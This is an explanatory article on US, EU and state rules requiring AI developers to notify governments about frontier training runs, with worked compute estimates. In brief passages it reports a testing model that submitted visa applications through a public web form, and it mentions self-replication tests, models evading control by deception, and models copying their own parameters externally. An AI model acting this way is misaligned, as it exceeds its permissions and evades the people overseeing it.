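# Government-mandated notifications about frontier AI training runs

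## What a training-run notification is

A training-run notification is information that the developer of a large AI model must send to a government body about the computation that produces the model. The government body need not approve anything, and the developer need not wait for an answer. Governments took up the idea in October 2023, when a US executive order told the Department of Commerce to collect such reports. The European Union and several American states have since passed laws with similar duties, and the US federal government returned to the subject in 2026. The European duty can apply before a run begins, while several of the others require nothing until a model is released to the public or something goes wrong.

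A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. A current model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. Software feeds the model a stretch of text split into word fragments (tokens), has it predict the next token, and measures the error. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, program and answer questions.

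Developers train a model in stages. They start with small experimental runs to test the design. They then do a much longer run, which builds the model's general abilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call this the "large pre-training run". Finally, they fine-tune the model with shorter training that improves it at particular tasks or at following instructions. Lawmakers have to decide which of these stages a law counts. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), covered all of them because it defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power".

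A frontier training run is meant to produce one of the most capable models of its time, and it uses thousands of specialised chips at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, says these runs usually last two to four months. Meta used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and an xAI cluster reached 100,000 chips in July 2024. Few organisations can afford computing on this scale. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

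A government might want notice of a model before it exists mainly to have time to prepare. An office that plans to examine a model needs staff, computers and tests ready. If preparation takes four weeks, an example Erben and colleagues use, the office needs at least four weeks' warning. Some harms from a released model may also be impossible to undo. The size of a training run also gives a rough forecast of the model's performance, because models trained with more computation have tended to perform better overall, though the forecast is poor for any single skill. Nobody can test the model at this stage, however, and Erben and colleagues concede that such early notice may be of limited use for assessing risk.

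The Commerce Department gave other reasons, most of them military. It wanted to know how many American companies were building such models, whether the defence industry could rely on the models, how well the companies guarded them, and what an adversary might do with one. Early notice is particularly relevant to theft, because a thief can copy a model's parameters during the training run, long before anyone has finished testing it.

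### Notification, registration and licensing

These words blur in public argument. What separates them is what the developer may do while the government stays silent.

A developer under a notification duty can continue training while the government reviews its notice. Under the proposed US rule, a company would have emailed the department each quarter about any large run it planned for the following six months. The department would have sent back questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. These deadlines would have applied only to the paperwork, so the company could have continued the run. The EU procedure allows a developer to argue, along with its notice, that its model does not belong in the most heavily regulated class. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument, but the developer can keep training in the meantime, and its legal duties still apply.

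An activity that requires registration is illegal without an entry in an official record, however safe it is. Once the entry is made, the developer can proceed without a reply from the government, as long as it maintains the entry. Licensing is stricter because the developer must wait for approval, so getting no reply has the same effect as a refusal.

A requirement's official name is an unreliable guide to whether it is a notification or a licence. US laboratories need a "registration" to hold certain dangerous pathogens, but the government can refuse an application, and the laboratory must not hold the pathogen while it waits. This registration is effectively a licence, because the laboratory cannot proceed if the government doesn't respond.

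A notification has consequences for the developer. In the EU, it identifies a model as subject to further duties, including safety evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify. However, the recipient cannot delay the training run on the basis of the notification alone.

### Five moments at which information can arrive

A government can receive information when a developer plans a training run, during the run, when it ends, when the developer releases the model, and after an incident. Up to the release, the earlier the information comes, the more the government can still do, but the less the developer knows.

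According to Erben and colleagues, a developer plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months before a training run, with only a rough idea of the model. It settles the design one to three months before the run. Two to six weeks before, it carries out scaling experiments, which are small trials that show how the design behaves as it grows. It can say with confidence how large the run will be only when it commits chips to a final configuration. Erben and colleagues recommend notice at that point, which they place anywhere from a few days to four weeks before the start. The Commission similarly reasons that a developer has to allocate computing capacity before a large pre-training run, so it should estimate the run's total compute beforehand and, if the estimate meets the EU threshold, notify within two weeks.

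Once the run is under way, the developer can measure its compute use instead of estimating it, and its plans may change. A developer that expected to stay under the EU threshold must keep tracking its actual and expected use, and must notify if the total seems likely to cross the threshold. Notification at this stage could become more important, because Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move to continuous training, in which a model keeps learning with no clear start or finish. A duty triggered by the start of a run would then be hard to apply.

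When the run ends, the developer knows how much computation it used and has a trained model to test. A report can now include results from red-team testing, in which people try to make the model fail or show dangerous abilities. Erben and colleagues suggest a fuller second submission at this stage and another when the model takes its final form. The second submission comes too late to affect the run, but it can still affect the release. The time between the end of the run and the release matters because the developer can start using the model internally straight away.

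Anyone can read the documents that accompany a model's release. The Illinois law, for example, requires public transparency reports for new frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A government that relies on such a report gets the same information as the public, at the same time.

An incident can fall anywhere in this sequence, including before release. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes a case from October 2026, when Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them. The disclosure came about two months after most of the applications and five months after the earliest, which gives some idea of how late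 an incident report can be when no deadline applies.

### Estimating the size of a run

A law that singles out frontier models before they exist needs something it can measure in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which the Commission itself grants is an imperfect proxy for ability. The Commission's formula for it has four terms:

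C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, U the average share of that peak that the chips achieve (their utilisation), and L the length of the run in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

N and L come from the developer's own schedule, and H from the manufacturer's data sheet. For NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many developers have used for large runs, H is close to 10^15 at the 16-bit precision common in training. Estimating utilisation takes more judgement. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues give a practical range of 20% to 60%. *Estimation*, the method guide of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives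 30% to 50% for large runs. In one of its worked examples, ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

Now take a hypothetical frontier run: 120,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, at 40% utilisation, for 75 days. The cluster is a little larger than xAI's was in July 2024. The calculation goes:

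- per second: 120,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4.8 × 10^19 operations
- per day (86,400 seconds): about 4.15 × 10^24 operations
- over 75 days: about 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The run passes the EU figure of 10^25 operations after about 2.4 days and the 2024 US proposal's figure of 10^26 after about 24 days.

The developer would know before the run started that it would exceed both thresholds. The total would be 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 20% utilisation and 4.7 × 10^26 at 60%. To stay under 10^26, the chips would have to average less than 13%, well outside the normal range. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in a developer's estimate, which here means anything from 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^26. An error of that size would matter for a run planned at 9 × 10^25 with a limit of 10^26, but this run would exceed both thresholds anywhere in that range. Timing is a tighter constraint than accuracy, because by two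 weeks after the start the run would already have performed 5.8 × 10^25 operations.

There is a second way to get the figure, which works from the model and ignores the hardware. For each token, the computation takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model, and about four more on the way back, when the software works out the adjustments. That gives

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters active at each step and D the number of tokens. The hypothetical run would fit a model with one trillion active parameters and 52 trillion tokens of data. The shortcut is quite accurate: for Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. Erben and colleagues would have developers report both figures, since a large gap between them would be a reason to ask questions.

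Neither formula specifies which computation to count. The Commission's general rule is to count any computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples for its own use and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. It does not count the computation used to test the model.

### Which regimes are in force

At the start of December 2026, the EU AI Act is the only one of the regimes in force that requires a notice based on the size of a training run. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market when the duties began.

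California's SB 53, which covers published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits in Illinois start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a consensus is emerging in such state bills around published safety frameworks, and that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

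The federal position is harder to classify. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September 2026, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Ten days later, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House now regarded incident reporting as mandatory. The White House's statement named no penalty for companies that fail to report incidents.

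China's filing system is also in force, but it concerns services offered to the public more than the training runs behind them. The American rules on dangerous pathogens are older than any of the AI laws.

Government-mandated notifications about frontier AI training runs began with a 2023 US executive order. Under the order, the Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a quarterly reporting rule that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

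## The 2023 US executive order and its quarterly reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies what to do about AI, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so, and from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023).

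### What section 4.2 required

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users from those abilities.

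Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Biological models were far smaller than language models, so a single threshold would have missed them. The duty also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, sat in one data centre and had links between its machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

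Developers had to report their current and planned training and the physical and digital protections around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team testing. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, wrote guidance on such testing, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests on these subjects had no results to report. Cluster owners had to report only the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster.

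The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to make factories fill urgent orders first or to pay for new production. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes how President Trump used it to make General Motors and other companies produce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

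The Act also gives the president broad power to gather information. The president may demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls. The bureau already surveyed defence suppliers under the Act. Because the Biden administration relied on an existing statute, it did not need a vote in Congress, but this also meant that the next president could end the programme unilaterally.

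### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use foundation models or planning to. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump dated the same day, reported Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's remarks on the plan at a Stanford University event. Under the plan, companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a large amount of computing power and about the safety tests they were running. The White House announced soon afterwards that it had used the Act to compel such reports.

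Very little is public about the companies' answers. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that companies had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. This is good evidence that companies replied and that some replies concerned future runs, but it does not establish that officials used them. The bureau had the answers when it drafted its proposed rule, but the published proposal includes neither the number of companies that replied nor a description of their plans.

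The test results may also have been hard to compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for their tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two companies could therefore both report a test on biological weapons after asking their models quite different questions.

### The proposed rule, step by step

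The bureau later called this a "pilot survey" in the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Its proposal of 11 September 2024 would have made the reporting an ongoing requirement. The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It also counted universities and research centres as companies.

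A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, as would acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. Planning to do either within six months was enough. The proposal in the Federal Register raised the order's minimum link speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner could not avoid reporting by spreading a fast-linked cluster over several sites. The proposal left biological models to a separate survey.

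The bureau would also count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Owners would have to state a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which means ignoring the higher figures that chip makers quote for calculations that skip zeros. Either choice can change a total by a factor of two.

The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips as fast as the H100. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run, in 29 days. With 30,000 such chips, the same run would take about 96 days, and the developer would have to report the run but not the cluster.

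A company would first send the bureau a short email identifying the activity. These notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered the next six months. A developer that planned a run for 1 September would report it on 15 April and again on 15 July. But if a company decided in late April to start a run in June, the bureau would not hear of it until 15 July, with the run already under way. Such cases would probably be rare at this scale, since developers usually plan the infrastructure months ahead.

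**The questions.** The bureau's questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer, had to address four subjects:

- current or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital protection of the training process
- the ownership and possession of model weights, and the measures that protect them
- the results of red-team testing, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives
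- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of concern to national security

The bureau could add subjects of its own, and the fourth one already left room for almost anything.

If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it after the bureau pointed out the gap, and another 14 days each time a gap remained. If the answers were complete but unclear, the company would have seven days to clarify them, though it could ask for an extension.

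The proposal set no deadlines for the bureau. If the bureau received a notice on 15 April and responded to each submission the day it arrived, the company's answers would be due on 15 May, a corrected version on 29 May and clarifications on 5 June. The bureau would need time to read each submission, so the exchange would take longer. A company that had planned its run for 1 June could start on schedule with questions still open.

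A company with nothing further to report would email an affirmation saying so on each filing date. After seven affirmations in a row, covering 21 months, it could stop sending them until it again had a training run or computing cluster to report. Companies that had completed the January survey would only have to update their answers.

### Confidentiality, numbers and uses

The Defense Production Act treats survey answers as confidential business information. The government may not publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them would be "contrary to the national defense". The same protection would have covered the quarterly reports, so competitors and the public would not have seen them, and outside researchers could not have checked a company's account of its own safety tests.

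The bureau estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies, a surprisingly wide range given that it had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. The low end reflects its view that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The high end allows for companies with computing clusters above the threshold for clusters. The bureau expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, but noted that updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

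The government wanted the information to help it make decisions about the defence industry. If too few companies were building suitable models, the government could act to stimulate development. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* suggests that this could mean government funding. Details of training and testing would help officials judge which models were reliable enough for military equipment, where a malfunction could kill someone. Details of cybersecurity would help them judge which models an adversary might disable or manipulate. Red-team results would show where the government needed to invest in defences against hostile uses of AI.

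*Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), by another law firm, Winston & Strawn, pointed out a use that the bureau had not emphasised. The reports would give the government advance notice of activities whose results it might want to restrict from export. This reading is plausible because the same bureau writes the export controls, though the bureau would still have needed a separate legal power to impose such a restriction.

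### Objections on legal authority

Mehra's brief makes the fullest case that section 4.2 went beyond the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president demand information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer it, and its purpose is to keep critical goods and services available for the national defence. Its definition of national defence includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra argues that the definition does not cover general worries about the misuse of AI.

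Mehra compares the order with earlier uses of the Act. Truman and Eisenhower used it to expand military production, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Carter to fund synthetic fuels during an energy crisis. In each case the country needed more of something tangible. Mehra argues that AI was not scarce, and puts the market's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion. To Mehra, the reporting duty looked more like preparation for future regulation, a purpose Congress had not authorised.

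Officials had given this suspicion some support. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and was trying to make sure regulators were prepared to manage the technology. Those aims are reasonable, but they are quite different from studying defence suppliers.

Two lines of case law could have supported a lawsuit based on this argument. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to read a statute as granting a power of great economic or political significance unless it does so clearly. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a federal agency in *West Virginia v. EPA*, and Mehra thinks courts might extend it to an executive order that directs an agency. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear connection, or "nexus", between an executive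 order and the purposes of the statute behind it, and did not consider theoretical benefits sufficient.

The best reply is that the Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base. A president does not need a shortage to use that power, because such a study is meant to find out whether one exists. Mehra's examples of vague social purposes, such as fraud, bias and the displacement of workers, come from the order's opening policy statements, whereas section 4.2 itself refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure. The bureau's proposal also tied each kind of information to a military use, which largely establishes the nexus that *Reich* requires.

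Mehra accepts part of this. The brief recommends a narrower order under the same Act, and Mehra expects courts to defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, a president can use the Act to question AI developers about specific threats and tangible defence needs. Much of the 2024 proposal would probably have met that standard, and its questions about cybersecurity and stolen weights almost certainly would have. The open-ended fourth subject would have been harder to defend. No court ruled on the matter while the order was in force.

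### Objections on burden and scope

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, said the department had not justified quarterly reporting and asked for annual reports instead. The bureau had estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. If 15 companies shared it equally, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That is little work for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. However, the bureau had not published its questions, so no company could check the estimate.

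Annual reports would also have defeated much of the rule's purpose. A frontier run usually lasts two to four months, so a company could plan, complete and release a model between reports. Even if each annual report had covered plans for the next six months, the government would have had no advance notice for the other half of the year.

Mehra also warns that compliance could delay products and help China catch up. Preparing answers does take staff away from other work, but no company had to wait for the bureau before training or releasing a model. Any delay would therefore have come only from the paperwork.

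In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first objection is hard to answer, because a developer that trains efficiently can stay below any fixed threshold. The second mostly concerned future projects, since training Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly available models of 2024, took less than half the threshold amount of compute.

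Some commenters wanted the government to collect more information. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers to share information, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary reporting route for company staff and third parties. These ideas address a weakness in the proposed rule, which would have left the bureau dependent on each company's description of its own work and made no use of the Act's powers to inspect premises or take sworn testimony. A registry would have let officials compare a company's reported runs with the chips it owned.

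### Objections on data security

The bureau would have held records of where the largest clusters were, how companies protected their weights, and which dangerous abilities their testers had found. These records would have been extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service. A single break-in could have exposed every company that reported, so the risk would have grown with each additional one.

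The confidentiality rule only partly answers the objection, because it stops officials from publishing the information but does not prevent theft. The bureau acknowledged that the data would be "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how it should collect and store them. Companies would have sent the first notice by email, though it needed to contain little more than the fact of a planned run or cluster. The bureau would have explained how to submit the detailed answers in later instructions. It had not settled on a storage system when it published the proposal, so the objection about theft remained unanswered.

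### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

A foreign developer could avoid section 4.2's main reporting duty by working abroad, even if it rented American computers to train its model. A companion provision therefore told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Until the department set its own criteria, the provision applied to models that exceeded the same 10^26 threshold and were trained on a cluster that met the order's test.

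Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to give the same information to the American provider, which would pass it to the department. They would also have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of names, addresses, payment methods and internet addresses. The department had a draft rule ready by late January 2024. This part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act did not affect it. The cloud company, rather than the developer, would have had to report, so the government would not have to rely on foreign developers to come forward.

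### The revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to regulate cloud companies. The department had not yet finalized the quarterly reporting rule.

After the order ended, the proposed rule remained on the department's spring 2025 agenda at the "Final Rule Stage", as reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025). The bureau could in principle have finished the rule, because the Defense Production Act provided a legal basis independent of the order, but the agenda entry does not establish that the new administration intended to do so. The rule is absent from a 2026 summary of the department's plans, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's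 *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, although that summary covers only regulations that affect international trade.

The government kept the answers that companies had already given, but these began to go out of date immediately, because a survey from January 2024 could describe the training runs companies were then planning but not the models they designed later. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, and that same month Mehra urged the new administration to use the Act for AI in a form that courts would accept.

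For new information, the department turned to agreements with developers. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before public release. Officials can learn more about a finished model from such tests than from a questionnaire, but the tests depend on the companies' consent, and the centre lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A new executive order in 2026 gave agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the new order's provisions for national security oversight of advanced models are voluntary and require neither licensing nor clearance before release.

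## Notifying the European Commission under the EU AI Act

The European Union's notification duty is part of a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Repealing the duty would take a vote of the EU's legislators, whereas President Trump ended the American programme by signing an order. The European notice is much shorter than the report the US Commerce Department wanted, and consists mainly of one number, the amount of training compute. But a model that requires a notice is also subject to safety duties, which the US proposal did not impose.

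### Which models need a notice

Article 51 of the Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and only developers of models in this class have to notify the European Commission. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A system that can only play chess or forecast the weather falls outside the class, however much compute was used to train it.

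A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Nobody can apply that test directly to a model that does not exist yet, so the Act also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise. The capability standard rises as the leading models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it through secondary legislation. The threshold is low by current standards, since Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much compute in 2024. The European Commission's online guide *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review.

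The duty to notify falls on the "provider", meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere and need not charge for the model. Offering a model through an online interface or publishing it for download counts as putting it on the market. A model kept inside the company can also count if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model must send its own notice if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

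The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, so successive fine-tuned versions should need only one notice. A new pre-training run starts a new model. Later training still counts toward the model's total compute. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, which is under the threshold, and another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning after release, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would require a notice for a model that customers were already using.

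### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the official text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Since the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run starts, the two weeks for a frontier model run from that estimate, even if training has not begun.

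The Act does not guarantee the Commission any warning before a training run starts. Suppose a developer plans to start training on 22 March. If it commits its chips and makes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, at least a week before the run. If it makes its estimate on 20 March instead, the deadline is 3 April, 12 days into the run. By then, the hypothetical run of 120,000 chips described earlier would have performed about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. The Act also requires developers to notify "without delay", which should bring most notices in sooner.

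A stricter reading would start the notification period much earlier. A developer that orders 120,000 chips for its next model knows months ahead that the run will exceed 10^25 operations, because a cluster of that size performs that many in under three days. The guidelines partly support this reading, since they call for a notice once a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. However, they also tie the estimate to the allocation of computing capacity without fixing a date for it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

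The Commission applied the same two-week deadline to runs already under way when the duty began on 2 August 2025. It expected any developer that was training or planning a systemic-risk model for the EU market on that date to notify it by 16 August.

### What the notice contains

The notice goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office has a dedicated mailbox for notifications and offers developers practical guidance.

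Article 52 asks for the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the Commission wants two things in particular:

- the estimated training compute, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 operations)
- a description of how the developer made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

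For the hypothetical run, the developer could report 3.1 × 10^26 operations and show how it calculated that figure. It would not have to describe the model's expected abilities or its plans for testing. It also would not have to say how it protects the parameters from theft, which was one of the US bureau's main questions.

The Commission largely has to trust the compute figures that developers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. For most frontier runs, an inaccurate figure would make little difference because the true one would be far above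 10^25. Checking matters more for runs close to the threshold and for developers that send no notice.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The Act treats this as exceptional, and the developer carries the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model will not match the most advanced models, which the developer should support with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts based on its scaling experiments. The Commission also strongly advises including other details relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and data preparation, so a developer that contests its classification discloses much more than one that accepts it.

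The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would have a reasonable case against a systemic-risk classification if the leading models had used ten times as much compute. The provider of the hypothetical run would have almost no case, because the run uses 31 times the threshold.

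The Commission holds that a model that needs safeguards still presents the risk, so safeguards do not help the developer's case. The developer should instead count them towards its duty to reduce the risk. The 2023 US order treated safeguards the same way in defining dual-use foundation models.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let the developer see the Commission's file and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for instance because further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

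### Designation without a notice

The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold to the class if it concludes, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

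This power partly makes up for a weakness of compute thresholds, which miss models that developers train efficiently. It works best after release, when the panel and the AI Office can examine what a model does. They are unlikely to spot an efficient model during training unless the developer or one of its employees tells them.

The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but did not. The developer's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not postpone them, and the Commission may also fine the developer. The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on developers' arguments since 2 August 2025, a year before it gained its other enforcement powers.

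### The documents and reports that follow

The AI Office learns from the notice that a large model is coming. Most of what the office might want to know about the model is in other documents, some of which the developer provides only on request.

| Material | When it is due | Sent or held |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Within two weeks of meeting the condition or knowing that the model will meet it | Sent |
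| Technical documentation | For each model on the EU market, kept current throughout its life | Held, and handed over on request |
| Safety and security framework (Code of Practice) | No date in the Act, but the risk duties it covers begin with the large pre-training run | Sent |
| Model report (Code of Practice) | Before the model goes on the EU market | Sent and kept current |
| Serious-incident report | Without undue delay | Sent |

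Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office can request the documentation for itself or for a national authority. Until it does, it may know the size of a training run but not the model's design. Developers must also give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model and publish a summary of the training content.

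The **Code of Practice** is a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help developers show that they comply with the Act. The Commission and the member states endorsed it on 1 August 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and calls for two main documents.

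The first document is a framework that sets out how the developer identifies systemic risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signatories must notify the AI Office of this framework, according to a summary of the Code by the law firm Steptoe. The second is a report on the individual model, which the developer must submit before putting the model on the market and then keep up to date. The report reaches the office much later than the Article 52 notice, but by then the developer has a trained model and test results to describe. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

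Developers that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. They must tell the AI Office what measures they take to do so and explain why these are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access than signatories do.

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters to an outside computer.

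### What the Commission can do with the information

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with developers, as Lawfare explains. In an answer reported by Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory that month. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists four main powers that began on 2 August:

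- **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, it can test a model and obtain the access it needs to do so.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.
- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

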